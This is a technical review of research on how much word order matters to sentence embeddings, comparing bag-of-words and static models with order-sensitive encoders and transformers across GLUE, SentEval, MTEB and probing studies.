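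Some errors are systematic. The search looks for the most probable sentence, so it tends to replace an unusual statement with a common one. It turned "The mouse chases the cat" into "The cat chases the mouse", and a bet in which the winner pays the loser into one in which the loser pays. In another sentence, an essay by Mao Zedong furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin. In the recovered version, Marx and Lenin furthered Mao's thesis, which is grammatical but historically impossible.

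### Recovered order on GLUE

Whitammer and colleagues also tested whether recovered sentences are good enough for GLUE. They fine-tuned BERT on ordinary sentences, then gave it test sentences in their original order, a random order, or the order the search had recovered.

| Task | Original order | Random order | Recovered order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (same sources) | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
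| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| STS-B (correlation) | 88.3 | 82.1 | 87.8 |
| CoLA (correlation) | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

Recovery made up for about three-quarters of the loss on MNLI, QNLI and MRPC, and all of it on RTE. On SST-2 it made up for only half, which is surprising because a review's sentiment seldom depends on word order. BERT had trained only on normal text, so awkward phrasing in the recovered reviews may have caused it to misclassify them even when the words made the sentiment clear.

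On MNLI, QNLI and SST-2, the recovered-order scores are within a point of those of BoW-BERT, which Hessel and Schofield trained on shuffled sentences without restoring the order. With either method, BERT can do these tasks without the original word order, though it scores four to six points lower.

### Limits of recovery

Word order is easier to recover when some of the text is already in order. In another experiment by Whitammer and colleagues, GPT-2 received passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) with only the last seven out of order. The true order was the most probable of the 5,040 possible orders 83% of the time. When GPT-2 weighted all the possible orders by their probability, it predicted the next token correctly 36.3% of the time, compared with 38.1% when it had the true order. But the passages came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, so it may have memorized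 some of them.

Without such context, long sentences are very hard to restore. Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on 100,000 pairs of fully shuffled and normal sentences. It exactly restored about 23% of short test sentences (averaging 12 words) but only 1% of long ones (averaging 47). For the long sentences, it often wrote fluent English that didn't match the original, so fluency is poor evidence that a model has recovered what a writer meant. These results may understate what GPT-2 can do, because Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately used a model that was pretrained on scrambled text and had never learned normal English before this.

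Exact matching is also a harsh test for sentences, which often have several acceptable orders. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* avoids this problem by using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one conventional order. When twelve language models had to answer without written reasoning, the best restored 31% of the expressions, and with reasoning the best restored 62%. On the Korean expressions the average was 5.7%, barely above the 4.3% expected from guessing among the 23 other orders. The experiments ran between October 2025 and January 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The expressions also test memory for set phrases more than the ability to work out who did what.

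### When words and order disagree

A model that relied only on what usually happens would misread "The onion chopped the chef". Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, tested whether BERT and GPT-2 represent such sentences correctly. For each layer of the model, they trained a small classifier, or probe, to tell from a noun's vector whether the noun is a subject or an object. Each probe learned from 864 subjects and 864 objects in ordinary sentences.

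When a noun had its usual role, the probes were accurate at every layer. When it had an unusual role, probes on the early layers predicted the usual one, and accuracy improved only after the middle layers. Most nouns in ordinary text have their usual role, so averaging over all nouns would have hidden the difference.

Papadimitriou and colleagues then swapped the subject and object in natural sentences to rule out help from the other words in the sentence. Both versions have the same words, but in the later layers the probes gave the same noun a different role in each. Both models therefore encode who did what based on word order, even when the resulting sentence is absurd. This doesn't show that the models use the information in a task such as entailment, since a probe can find information that a model doesn't use.

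Papadimitriou and colleagues also scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places. The probes then did little better than guessing on nouns in unusual roles. They take this to mean that knowing a word's rough position isn't enough to identify its role. But moving words two places can turn "chef chopped onion" into "onion chopped chef", and the original roles can't be recovered from the scrambled sentence.

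People sometimes choose a plausible meaning over the one the word order expresses. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025) cites several experiments, including one by Edward Gibson and colleagues, in which people read sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took them to mean that the daughter received the candle. Researchers disagree about whether people misunderstand such sentences while reading them or make the error later, when answering questions about them.

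The noisy-channel account treats this as a reasonable inference from unreliable input. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025) expresses it with Bayes' rule:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | intended) × P(intended).

Suppose that people are 1,000 times as likely to want to say that a daughter received a candle as that a candle received a daughter, and that speakers drop the word "to" one time in 100 (both numbers are invented). The odds are then 1,000 × 1/100, or 10 to 1, that the speaker meant "gave the candle to the daughter".

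The same rule helps explain why English keeps a strict word order that is usually redundant. Mahowald and colleagues imagine a language that puts the subject first 70% of the time and the object first 30% of the time. If dogs bite men 99 times as often as men bite dogs, a listener who hears "man bit dog" should still think there is only about a 2% chance that the man did the biting. Word order can override a listener's expectations only if speakers also follow the rule when the meaning is clear without it.

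### Brain responses to scrambled sentences

*Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* (Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues, 2020) scanned the brains of 47 people as they read 12-word sentences, one word at a time. The researchers scrambled some of the sentences by swapping neighbouring words one, three, five or seven times. With seven swaps, one sentence became "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts".

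Brain regions that specialise in language responded as strongly to these sentences as to normal ones. In the first experiment, the signal rose 1.06% above its resting level for normal sentences. The rise was 0.06 points higher with seven swaps, a difference well within the margin of error, and 0.73 points lower for lists of unrelated words. In the second experiment, the researchers moved related words as far apart as possible, and the response fell almost to the level for unrelated words. Mollica and colleagues conclude that the brain combines nearby words into meanings without needing correct word order.

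Even the sentences with the most local swaps kept much of their order, since seven swaps moved only about four of the 12 words. Readers may also have repaired the sentences as they read. Mollica and colleagues thought this unlikely, because people given unlimited time were worse at restoring sentences with more swaps.

Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the repair explanation more directly in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*. They showed 72 participants sentences one word at a time and let them rearrange the words at each step. Participants could turn the locally scrambled sentences into fairly grammatical ones, though often not the originals. They had much more trouble with backwards sentences, even though reversing a sentence keeps related words close together.

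Kauf and colleagues then scanned 21 people. Backward sentences produced only about 67% of the normal response, although they should have produced all of it if nearby related words were enough. Grammatical nonsense, in which the words don't normally go together, produced about 97%. These results favour the view that readers restore the order and then use it. However, the rearranging task had no time limit, so it doesn't prove that people can repair sentences as fast as they read them in the scanner.

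In both studies, the strength of a brain response is also weak evidence of whether readers understood a sentence correctly. Mollica and colleagues only asked participants whether a given word had appeared, and Kauf and colleagues only asked whether a given word was the last one they had read. Someone who mixed up who did what to whom could have done just as well on either task.

### Why recoverable order isn't enough

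Suppose that the words of every sentence did reveal who did what. A bag-of-words model would still need to know how the words combine. Consider four sets of words and the animal that most likely acts in each:

- "cat", "chased", "mouse": the cat
- "cat", "fled", "mouse": the mouse
- "cat", "chased", "dog": the dog
- "cat", "fled", "dog": the cat

People can easily work these out, but a logistic regression on averaged static word vectors can't answer "Does the cat act?" correctly for all four. Its score for a sentence is a constant plus the average of a separate score for each word. Together, the two sets where the answer is "yes" contain "cat" twice and "chased", "mouse", "fled" and "dog" once each, and so do the two where the answer is "no". Both pairs therefore have the same total score, so the classifier can't put both "yes" sets above its threshold and both "no" sets below it. Extra layers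 between the average and the answer could solve the problem, but the model would have to learn from training how each verb changes the roles.

The methods that do recover order have a lot of help. Mahowald and colleagues' network receives the verb and the two nouns separately, so it doesn't have to find them in an average. Whitammer and colleagues' search uses BERT, a language model trained on ordered text, and it tried about 28,000 orders for each newspaper sentence. They are right that the search and BERT together can work from a bag of words, but we learn little from this about what a simple average can do.

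A model trained on a language can still fail when the words of a sentence are scrambled. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, hid one word in each sentence and had two multilingual transformers predict it. When they fully scrambled the sentences, accuracy fell almost to zero in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian. The right word was rarely among the top five guesses.

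World knowledge also can't explain why TF-IDF, which only counts words, did so well on the classification tasks in 2016. When it gets an item right, it's probably because the item doesn't depend on who did what, rather than because the words reveal that.

### Rare sentences can still matter

The estimates suggest that readers need word order to tell who did what in perhaps 11% to 22% of English clauses with two nouns, and in a smaller share once we include clauses with pronouns. These estimates don't cover negation, comparisons, the order of events or which words a modifier belongs to. The whole-sentence experiments do, but they don't separate sentences that are truly ambiguous without order from those where the search failed.

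A model that fails on sentences that depend on word order could still score well on a benchmark, even if such sentences are fairly common. If 10% of the items in a test with two equally common labels required knowing the word order, a model that guessed on those items and got the rest right would score 95%. Mahowald and colleagues similarly argue that models trained on scrambled text can do well on average while failing on the sentences that depend on order.

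Those sentences include many that people care about, such as who helped, hired or hurt whom, and surprising statements, which are often the ones most worth making. "Does marijuana cause cancer?" is easy to restore from its words because "Does cancer cause marijuana?" makes no sense. But "Does insomnia cause depression?" and "Does depression cause insomnia?" are both sensible questions, so a bag-of-words model can't determine which one someone asked, however much world knowledge it has.

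## How much is due to word vectors, training and test procedure?

A bag-of-words model can match an order-sensitive one for reasons that have little to do with how often word order determines meaning. Both may get most of their score from the same pretrained word vectors. The scoring procedure may favour one of them. Or the order-sensitive model may not have learned how word order affects meaning, because its training never required it.

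### Encoders with random weights

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, measured how much an encoder's training adds to the word vectors it starts from. They built three encoders with random weights, gave them all the same GloVe vectors, and trained only the logistic regression on top for each task.

- The random projection multiplies each word's 300 numbers by a fixed grid of random numbers to get 4,096 new ones. It then combines the words by taking the average or the largest value in each position. Neither depends on word order, so this encoder is order-blind.
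- The random LSTM reads the sentence in both directions and combines its running states in the same way. It is order-sensitive.
- The echo state network is a simpler recurrent network, also with random weights and also reading in both directions. Its state after word i is hᵢ = f(W eᵢ + V hᵢ₋₁), where eᵢ is the word's vector and W and V are random. Scaling V down makes the influence of earlier words fade. This encoder is order-sensitive too.

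The table compares them with a plain average of GloVe vectors and with two trained recurrent networks, InferSent and SkipThought. The mean score also includes MR, CR, MPQA and SUBJ.

| Encoder | Order-sensitive? | SST-2 | TREC | MRPC | SICK entailment | SICK relatedness | STS-B | Mean of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (300 numbers) | no | 80.0 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 70.5 | 79.9 |
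| Random projection (4,096) | no | 81.8 | 88.8 | 73.9 | 82.7 | 85.5 | 68.5 | 81.8 |
| Random LSTM (4,096) | yes | 81.5 | 86.5 | 74.1 | 81.8 | 85.5 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| Echo state network (4,096) | yes | 83.0 | 87.9 | 73.4 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 74.4 | 82.7 |
| SkipThought (4,800) | yes | 82.9 | 88.4 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 85.8 | 68.9 | 82.4 |
| InferSent (4,096) | yes | 83.5 | 90.8 | 76.4 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 77.3 | 84.5 |

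InferSent scores 4.7 points higher than the plain average, and the random projection closes 2.0 points of that gap with no training and no information about word order. On SICK entailment, the random projection beats SkipThought by three points, although SkipThought was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors.

Random projections can help when the encoder takes the largest value in each position, because this creates new features. Each feature records roughly whether the sentence contains any word whose vector points strongly in some random direction, and a classifier with thousands of such features has more ways to separate the classes. If the encoder only averaged the projected vectors, a linear classifier working on single sentences would in principle gain nothing, because it could achieve the same effect by adjusting its own weights.

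The random projection and the random LSTM have the same mean score, so the LSTM's access to word order made no difference overall. The echo state network is 0.9 points ahead of the random projection, but two-thirds of that lead comes from STS-B. The random projection scored 68.5 on STS-B in the main results and 72.1 in an appendix, although its weights were drawn in the same way. On the other nine tasks, the echo state network leads by an average of 0.3 points. The random projection is ahead on TREC and MRPC in Wieting and Kiela's table, although they write that the echo state network won on every task. They attribute most of the echo state network's advantage to having more settings to tune.

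This comparison isolates what word order adds in an untrained encoder. A trained encoder might gain more from it. InferSent, which is trained, beats the best random encoder for each task by an average of 1.7 points, though some of that could come from learning how word meanings are related on SNLI and MNLI, rather than from using word order.

### Do the word vectors carry the score?

Wieting and Kiela conclude that most of the power of such systems comes from good word vectors. One of their own controls supports this more strongly for sentiment tasks than for tasks that compare two sentences. They replaced the GloVe vectors with random ones, so that "good" was no closer to "great" than to "awful". The best scores of the random projection and random LSTM fell by 9.3 points on SST-2 and 8.6 on MR, which test sentiment, but by only 1.4 on SICK entailment and 0.9 on MRPC. In these two-sentence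 tasks, a system can still use random vectors to detect that the same word occurs in both sentences.

They also averaged random word vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Such an average records little more than which words a sentence contains, yet these averages reached 88.5% on SUBJ, compared with 50% for guessing and 92.5% for the best encoder with GloVe vectors. Pretrained word vectors matter a good deal for sentiment, but on several tasks a classifier can get most of its score by learning which words go with which label. TF-IDF's success in 2016 is consistent with that.

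### Vector size and normalisation

Larger embeddings usually score higher when a logistic regression is trained on them, and early studies often compared small bag-of-words embeddings with large recurrent ones. Wieting and Kiela criticise the 2016 comparison of FastSent with much larger embeddings. They also enlarged their random encoders to 24,576 dimensions. The echo state network then scored 92.2% on TREC, the same as SkipThought in 2016, and the random projection scored 89.5%. That gap may mean that word order helps with classifying question types, though at 4,096 dimensions the random projection scored higher.

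Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, found the same effect of size without random projections. They trained word2vec vectors, another common kind of static word vector, in several sizes and averaged them. Scores on six classification tasks rose with size. At equal sizes, the Universal Sentence Encoder and Sent2Vec, which averages vectors for words and short word sequences, did little or no better than the plain average.

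Cosine similarity causes a different problem, because it depends heavily on anything all the embeddings have in common. For example, two sentences with the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, so they look almost identical. If every sentence in the collection has a first number near 10, that number doesn't help distinguish these two. Subtracting the average embedding, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

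Eger and colleagues applied this kind of correction to nine encoders on STS-B. They subtracted the mean of each embedding position, divided by its standard deviation, and scaled every embedding to the same length. The table gives the correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings for six of the encoders.

| Encoder | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 0.41 | 0.62 |
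| Average of word2vec vectors (800 numbers) | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Weighted average of GloVe vectors | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| InferSent | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sent2Vec | 0.67 | 0.71 |

InferSent's lead over the GloVe average shrank from 26 points to five, and the larger word2vec average matched InferSent. Sent2Vec overtook the Universal Sentence Encoder for first place. The weighted average hardly changed, probably because the method of Arora and colleagues already removes the main component the embeddings share.

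Normalising the embeddings before giving them to a trained classifier had smaller effects. It still changed the ranking of the larger word2vec average, the Universal Sentence Encoder and Sent2Vec, so Eger and colleagues recommend tuning normalisation for each encoder and task.

These corrections mostly help bag-of-words models, so unequal sizes and missing normalisation can't explain why such models did well, but the use of cosine similarity might. SkipThought's cosine score on the 2014 STS collection was less than half of FastSent's, but its score on STS-B with a trained predictor nearly matches that of the plain average. The datasets differ, but this fits the suggestion by Hill and colleagues that cosine similarity is a poor measure for some embeddings.

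The classifier could also miss information about word order, because logistic regression can use only what an embedding makes available in a fairly simple form. Eger and colleagues cite results in which replacing it with a small neural network raised InferSent's scores by 2.2 points and those of another recurrent encoder by 3.4.

A programming flaw inflated some scores for order-sensitive models. Encoders process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros. InferSent's original code included these zeros when taking the largest value in each dimension, so a negative maximum became zero. Because of how SentEval sorted sentences into batches, this happened much more often to one class than the other. In the product reviews (CR), it affected 59% of the sentences, and 82% of those were positive, so the classifier could learn the label partly from the zeros. A random LSTM scored 84.0%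 on CR with the flaw and 78.7% without it. InferSent's published score was 86.3%, and the version that Wieting and Kiela trained without the flaw scored 83.4%.

### What embeddings retain about order

Recurrent networks might fail to benefit from word order because their sentence embeddings don't preserve it. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested this with three probes trained on sentence embeddings. The first predicts which of eight ranges the sentence's length falls in. The second predicts whether a given word occurs in the sentence. The third is given two of the sentence's words and predicts which came first. Adi and colleagues compared averages of word2vec vectors with embeddings from an LSTM autoencoder.

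The averages were good at recording which words occurred, and with 100 or 300 dimensions they beat the LSTM on that probe by a wide margin. They also gave the correct length range 45% to 65% of the time, against about 20% for always choosing the most common range. Positive and negative numbers cancel out in averaging, so the average of many vectors tends to have smaller values than the average of a few, and its size roughly indicates the number of words.

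On word order, the largest LSTM was right 91% of the time and the averages 70%. An order-blind model can beat the 50% expected from guessing because some words usually come before others in English. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence embedding and gave the probe only the two words, its accuracy fell by just three points. Those three points may come from the other words in the sentence. If a sentence contains "chased", for example, "cat" is more likely to have come before "mouse".

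They then shuffled the words of every sentence, so that typical English word order no longer helped. The averaged word vectors fell to 50% accuracy on the order probe. The LSTM lost only a little accuracy on all three probes, although it had trained on normal sentences. It was therefore recording word sequences in general, largely regardless of whether they followed English word order.

SkipThought depended more on normal English. With shuffled words, its accuracy fell from 82.1% to 68.2% on length, from 79.7% to 76.4% on word content, and from 81.1% to 76.5% on order. Its embeddings still contained a good deal of information about the order of the shuffled words.

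A sentence embedding can record which word came first without recording who did what. "The professor helped the student" and "the student was helped by the professor" have the nouns in opposite orders, but the professor does the helping in both. In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) tested directly whether embeddings capture these roles. Their probe takes a sentence embedding, a noun and a verb, and predicts whether the noun is doing the verb's action. They generated active sentences, passive ones and ones with relative clauses, using only people as nouns so that no role was implausible. They also kept some noun–verb combinations out of the training set so the probe couldn't memorise them.

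An order-blind model should score 50% on this test, and Ettinger and colleagues used an average of word vectors to check that nothing besides word order gave away the answer. InferSent did no better than guessing. SkipThought and an autoencoder trained on damaged sentences scored a little over 60%. These networks all receive words in order, but their embeddings contained little usable information about roles. BERT does better, since Papadimitriou and colleagues recovered roles from its individual word vectors even when the words stayed the same.

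An embedding that retains more information about word order doesn't necessarily score higher on the standard tasks. On the test of detecting swapped neighbouring words, Wieting and Kiela got 69.4% with SkipThought, 62.9% with the echo state network and 57.3% with InferSent. But InferSent has the highest mean on the ten standard tasks, and SkipThought has the lowest of the three.

Studies of which recorded properties matter have given contradictory results. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, found that encoders that better recorded which words a sentence contained also did better on every standard task. Eger and colleagues analysed 11 other encoders and found almost no such correlation (0.04). Task performance instead correlated most strongly with how well the encoders recorded sentence length (0.83). The first group of encoders had similar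 designs and the second was more varied, so these correlations seem to depend on which encoders are in the sample.

### Training that doesn't reward order

A network learns to use word order only if doing so reduces its training error. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, make this argument about models that match images with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP. These models learn by contrastive training. For an image x with the correct caption y, and a batch of candidate captions y₁, …, yₙ that includes y, a standard form of the training error is

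−log [exp(s(x, y)) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, yⱼ))],

where s is the model's similarity score. The error falls as the correct caption's score rises above the others. If the other captions describe different scenes, they contain different words, and the model can make the error very small by matching words to objects. It needs word order only if the batch contains "the grass is eating the horse" as well as "the horse is eating the grass". Captions that people write for random photographs almost never include such a pair.

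When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of image captions, most of the models they tested lost little accuracy at finding the matching image. They then trained CLIP further, adding reordered captions as wrong answers. Its accuracy at picking the original caption from five versions rose from 46% to 86% (guessing gives 20%). Some of that gain may come from learning to prefer grammatical captions, which doesn't require using order to understand the scene. Gadd (2026), in *Symphonym*, reports a similar effect in an encoder that matches place names by sound. The share of random anagrams that passed its threshold for a match fell from 70.5% to 5.0% after its training included reordered names as non-matches.

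Dasgupta and colleagues tested the training explanation on sentences alone. They paired sentences such as "the woman is more cheerful than the man" either with themselves, as entailments, or with reversed versions such as "the man is more cheerful than the woman", as contradictions. InferSent, trained on SNLI, got 50.4% of these pairs right. It labeled most of them entailments, as its training data would encourage, since only 8.5% of the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the highest lexical overlap are contradictions.

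Dasgupta and colleagues then trained InferSent from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparison pairs, including some with "less" or "not". Its accuracy on new comparison pairs of all three types rose from 45% to over 99%, so the network's design had not prevented it from using word order. But the test pairs followed the same sentence patterns as the training pairs, so InferSent may have learned a rule about "more than" and "less than" without getting better at using order in general.

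InferSent's accuracy on SNLI hardly changed, rising from 84.84% to 84.96%, even though only the later version could handle order in comparisons. The extra training that Pham and colleagues gave RoBERTa also had little effect on its GLUE scores. Although poor training can explain why a model ignores order, only the content of the test can explain why this lowers its score so little.

### Phrases as sums of their parts

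More recent embedding models still represent many short phrases almost as the sum of their words. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore", with the sum of the separate embeddings of their two parts. The mean cosine was 0.85 for models from Google and Mistral and 0.61 for one from OpenAI. A linear formula fitted to the data raised these figures to 0.92, 0.91 and 0.77 respectively.

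A high cosine means little unless unrelated phrases have a much lower one. BERT's compounds had a cosine of 0.89 with the sum of their parts, higher than for any of the three newer models. But random pairs of BERT's compounds were often nearly as similar, while for the newer models the two sets of cosines were clearly separate.

Adding the vectors of a compound's two parts gives the same result for "boathouse" and "houseboat". Nagar and colleagues also weighted the first and second parts differently, which would help if one position consistently contributed more, but this raised the mean cosine by at most 0.002. However, English compounds come in a fixed order, and the study didn't compare reversed pairs, so a model could distinguish a boathouse from a houseboat and still get these results.

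*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested whole sentences using 2,458 requests from a dialogue dataset, such as one for an adventure film at a particular cinema. Each request had three or four labels for concepts such as location or genre. The researchers averaged the embeddings of sentences with the same labels, calculated one vector per concept, and predicted the average for a new combination by adding its concept vectors. For SBERT, a BERT-style sentence encoder, the prediction had a mean cosine of 0.78 with the true average, compared with 0.49 when they mismatched labels and embeddings. The true average was among the five candidates nearest the prediction 59% of the time.

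Averaging many sentences removes most of what is particular to each one, including its word order, and the labels don't record who does what. The result of Guo and colleagues therefore shows that topics roughly add up, which may partly explain why averaging static vectors taken from a transformer works. It doesn't rule out that the embeddings also encode order. Even with a cosine of 0.85, two vectors are about 32 degrees apart, and that angle could easily accommodate a difference between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

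### Telling the explanations apart

If good word vectors were hiding the value of word order, an order-sensitive encoder should beat a bag-of-words encoder when both use poor vectors. But when Wieting and Kiela used random word vectors, the random LSTM's best score was lower than the random projection's on nine of the ten tasks and equal on SICK entailment. The test would be more convincing with trained encoders, which could learn to make up for the poor vectors.

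If the test procedure is responsible for the gap between order-sensitive and bag-of-words models, the gap should change when the same frozen embeddings are compared at equal size, with normalisation and a stronger classifier. On STS-B, normalisation removes most of InferSent's lead over the GloVe average, which suggests that the original lead had little to do with word order.

To separate the effect of training from that of test content, researchers could train order-blind and order-sensitive encoders of the same size from the same word vectors, each with and without reordered sentences as negative examples. They would then score all four on the standard tasks and on role swaps. If the extra examples helped the order-sensitive encoder only on role swaps, the standard tasks must contain few items that depend on word order. If they helped it on both, word order does matter on the standard tasks,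 and the earlier recurrent networks hadn't learned to use it.

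## Do bag-of-words models still keep up with current embedding models?

Bag-of-words models now match some small or older transformers at representing sentences, but they are well behind the best current embedding models. The gap is much larger for document search than for comparing two sentences. Word order may explain some of the gap, but we can't tell how much by comparing finished models, because the transformers have other advantages.

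### Making static vectors from a transformer

Developers now build order-blind models out of order-sensitive ones. Wada and colleagues start from GTE-base, a BERT-sized transformer trained to produce sentence embeddings, and derive one fixed vector for each of 150,000 English words:

1. For each word, they collect 100 sentences that contain it, run them through GTE-base, and average the 100 vectors that its last layer gives the word. "Bank" therefore gets a single vector that mixes its financial and riverside senses.
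2. They represent 100,000 sentences as averages of these word vectors and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the averages vary most. They drop the top seven directions and keep the next 256 or 512.
3. They adjust the word vectors until the averages reproduce the similarities that GTE-base gives to pairs of sentences.

Some of the directions with the most variation reflect style more than meaning, so dropping them is less wasteful than it sounds. The top direction has "haha" and "omg" at one end and "permits" and "manufacturers" at the other, and it correlates at −0.63 with human ratings of how formal emails are.

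The third step uses batches of 128 sentences. For each sentence i, it turns the transformer's cosine similarities with the other sentences, sᵢⱼ, into shares that add up to 1:

p(i, j) = exp(sᵢⱼ / 0.05) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sᵢₖ / 0.05).

If there were only two other sentences, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.7, their shares would be 88% and 12%. The static model's averages give a second set of shares, and training brings these closer to the transformer's. Training also makes the vectors of articles and prepositions much shorter relative to those of nouns, so they count for less in the average.

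All three steps matter. On the 56 English datasets then in MTEB, the version with 256 numbers per word averaged 44.2 after the first step, 49.9 after the second and 52.0 after the third. Doing the third step without the second gave only 44.4.

Model2Vec, an earlier tool, uses a simpler method. It runs each word through a transformer separately to get a vector, then trains these vectors so that their average for a sentence is close to the transformer's embedding of that sentence. Finally, it shortens the vectors and gives frequent words less weight. WordLlama, a similar tool, takes its vectors from the input layer of a large language model and trains them on labelled data.

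These models are attractive because they are fast. On an ordinary processor, the static model of Wada and colleagues took 0.4 seconds to process one of the STS datasets, while GTE-base took 53 seconds. LLM2Vec, which uses a language model with eight billion parameters, took more than 10,000 seconds.

### English benchmarks

Wada and colleagues report an average over the 33 MTEB datasets that consist of sentences rather than longer documents.

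| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | static, older | 53.68 |
| WordLlama | static | 60.40 |
| Model2Vec | static | 62.37 |
| SimCSE (2021) | transformer | 62.75 |
| Wada and colleagues, 512 numbers | static | 64.06 |
| MiniLM-L6 | small transformer | 65.95 |
| GTE-base | transformer, the static model's teacher | 71.51 |
| LLM2Vec | large transformer | 72.94 |

The new static model ignores word order, yet it scores 1.3 points higher than SimCSE and 10.4 points higher than fastText. It scores 7.5 points lower than its teacher, GTE-base, which means it closes 58% of the gap between fastText and GTE-base.

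The appendix of the paper breaks the scores down by type of task, this time for all 56 datasets.

| Task type (datasets) | Static, 512 numbers | SimCSE | GTE-base | Static model's gap to GTE-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (15) | 32.0 | 21.8 | 54.1 | 22.1 |
| Clustering (11) | 37.1 | 33.4 | 46.8 | 9.7 |
| Classification (12) | 68.0 | 67.3 | 77.2 | 9.2 |
| Reranking (4) | 51.1 | 47.5 | 57.7 | 6.6 |
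| Sentence similarity (10) | 75.6 | 79.1 | 82.0 | 6.4 |
| Pair classification (3) | 79.0 | 73.7 | 85.3 | 6.3 |
| Summarisation (1) | 30.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 0.8 |

The static model does much worse than GTE-base at retrieval, which is finding the documents that answer a query. SimCSE scores ten points lower than the static model, even though it has access to word order. SimCSE beats the static model only on similarity and on the single summarisation dataset.

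Among the similarity datasets, the gap is widest on SICK, where the 256-dimensional static model scores 68.0 and GTE-base scores 79.4. On STS14, the 2014 collection, the scores are 75.9 and 80.1, and the static model narrowly beats MiniLM-L6. Better word vectors also helped less on SICK, where the static model improves on fastText by 7.9 points, compared with 13.1 on STS14.

This is consistent with word order mattering more on SICK, whose designers included role swaps. But they also made many pairs that differ mainly by "not", and one short word may barely change an average of word vectors. Part of the gap may therefore come from cosine similarity. With a trained predictor, Wieting and Kiela's order-blind random projection came within three points of InferSent on SICK relatedness, which suggests that order-blind embeddings contain more of the relevant information than cosine similarity measures.

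The second-widest gap, 9.3 points, is on STS22, a set of news articles. The articles' length is a more likely explanation than role swaps, since averaging over a whole article loses detail.

### The 2026 leaderboards

Static models are much further behind the best models on MTEB's multilingual leaderboard. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from February 2026. The static model potion-multilingual-128M, from the developers of Model2Vec, scored 47.2. Google's gemini-embedding-001 scored 68.4, llama-embed-nemotron-8b 69.5 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B 70.6.

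Qwen3-Embedding-8B has about 59 times as many parameters as the static model and leads it by 23 points. The transformer granite-107m-multilingual, which is similar in size to the static model, scored 51.8 and leads it by only 4.6 points.

Scores on this leaderboard also depend on which languages a model covers. BGE-base, an English transformer that Model2Vec's developers used to make one of their English static models, scored only 43.8. That is below potion-multilingual, presumably because many of the tests are in languages that BGE-base was barely trained on.

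*StaRSE* (Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues, 2026) trained a static encoder for Russian on pairs of neighbouring sentences, paraphrases, and search queries with matching passages. To save space, the model stores only the sign of each number in a word's vector, plus the vector's length. The whole model takes up 11.3 megabytes.

On a Russian version of MTEB with 23 tasks, the static model StaRSE averages 51.2, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier static model, 53.8 for the small transformer ruBERT-tiny-turbo and 74.2 for the much larger GigaEmbeddings. StaRSE beats the small transformer on classification and clustering but trails it by almost ten points on both retrieval and sentence similarity. Its average is probably slightly inflated, because Malashenko and colleagues chose the settings for the last stage of training based on how they affected scores on this same benchmark.

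Entailment is the only type of task where StaRSE doesn't improve on older static models. The static models all score between 50 and 53, close to chance, while GigaEmbeddings scores 79.6. But ruBERT-tiny-turbo scores only 56.3 even though it has access to word order, so that access isn't enough to do well on entailment.

### What else separates the models

The gap between a static model and its teacher reflects more than the value of word order. A transformer also gains from using context to distinguish the senses of words like "bank", which often doesn't require word order. The static model of Wada and colleagues also ignores capital letters and punctuation, which may lower its scores.

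Size and training make a large difference even among models that use word order. On the Russian benchmark, GigaEmbeddings beats ruBERT-tiny-turbo by 20 points, while ruBERT-tiny-turbo beats StaRSE by less than three. GigaEmbeddings and ruBERT-tiny-turbo both have access to word order, so access can't explain the gap between them, though better use of word order could explain some of it.

Wada and colleagues also made static models from other transformers, and the gap between a static model and its teacher (the transformer it was made from) depends heavily on the teacher. With SimCSE as the teacher, the static model averaged 48.83 on the 56 datasets and SimCSE averaged 48.86, though the static model was 4.7 points better at retrieval and 4.3 points worse at similarity. With GTE-base, the static model trailed by 12 points overall. The tests were the same for both teachers, so these gaps don't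 measure the value of word order on them.

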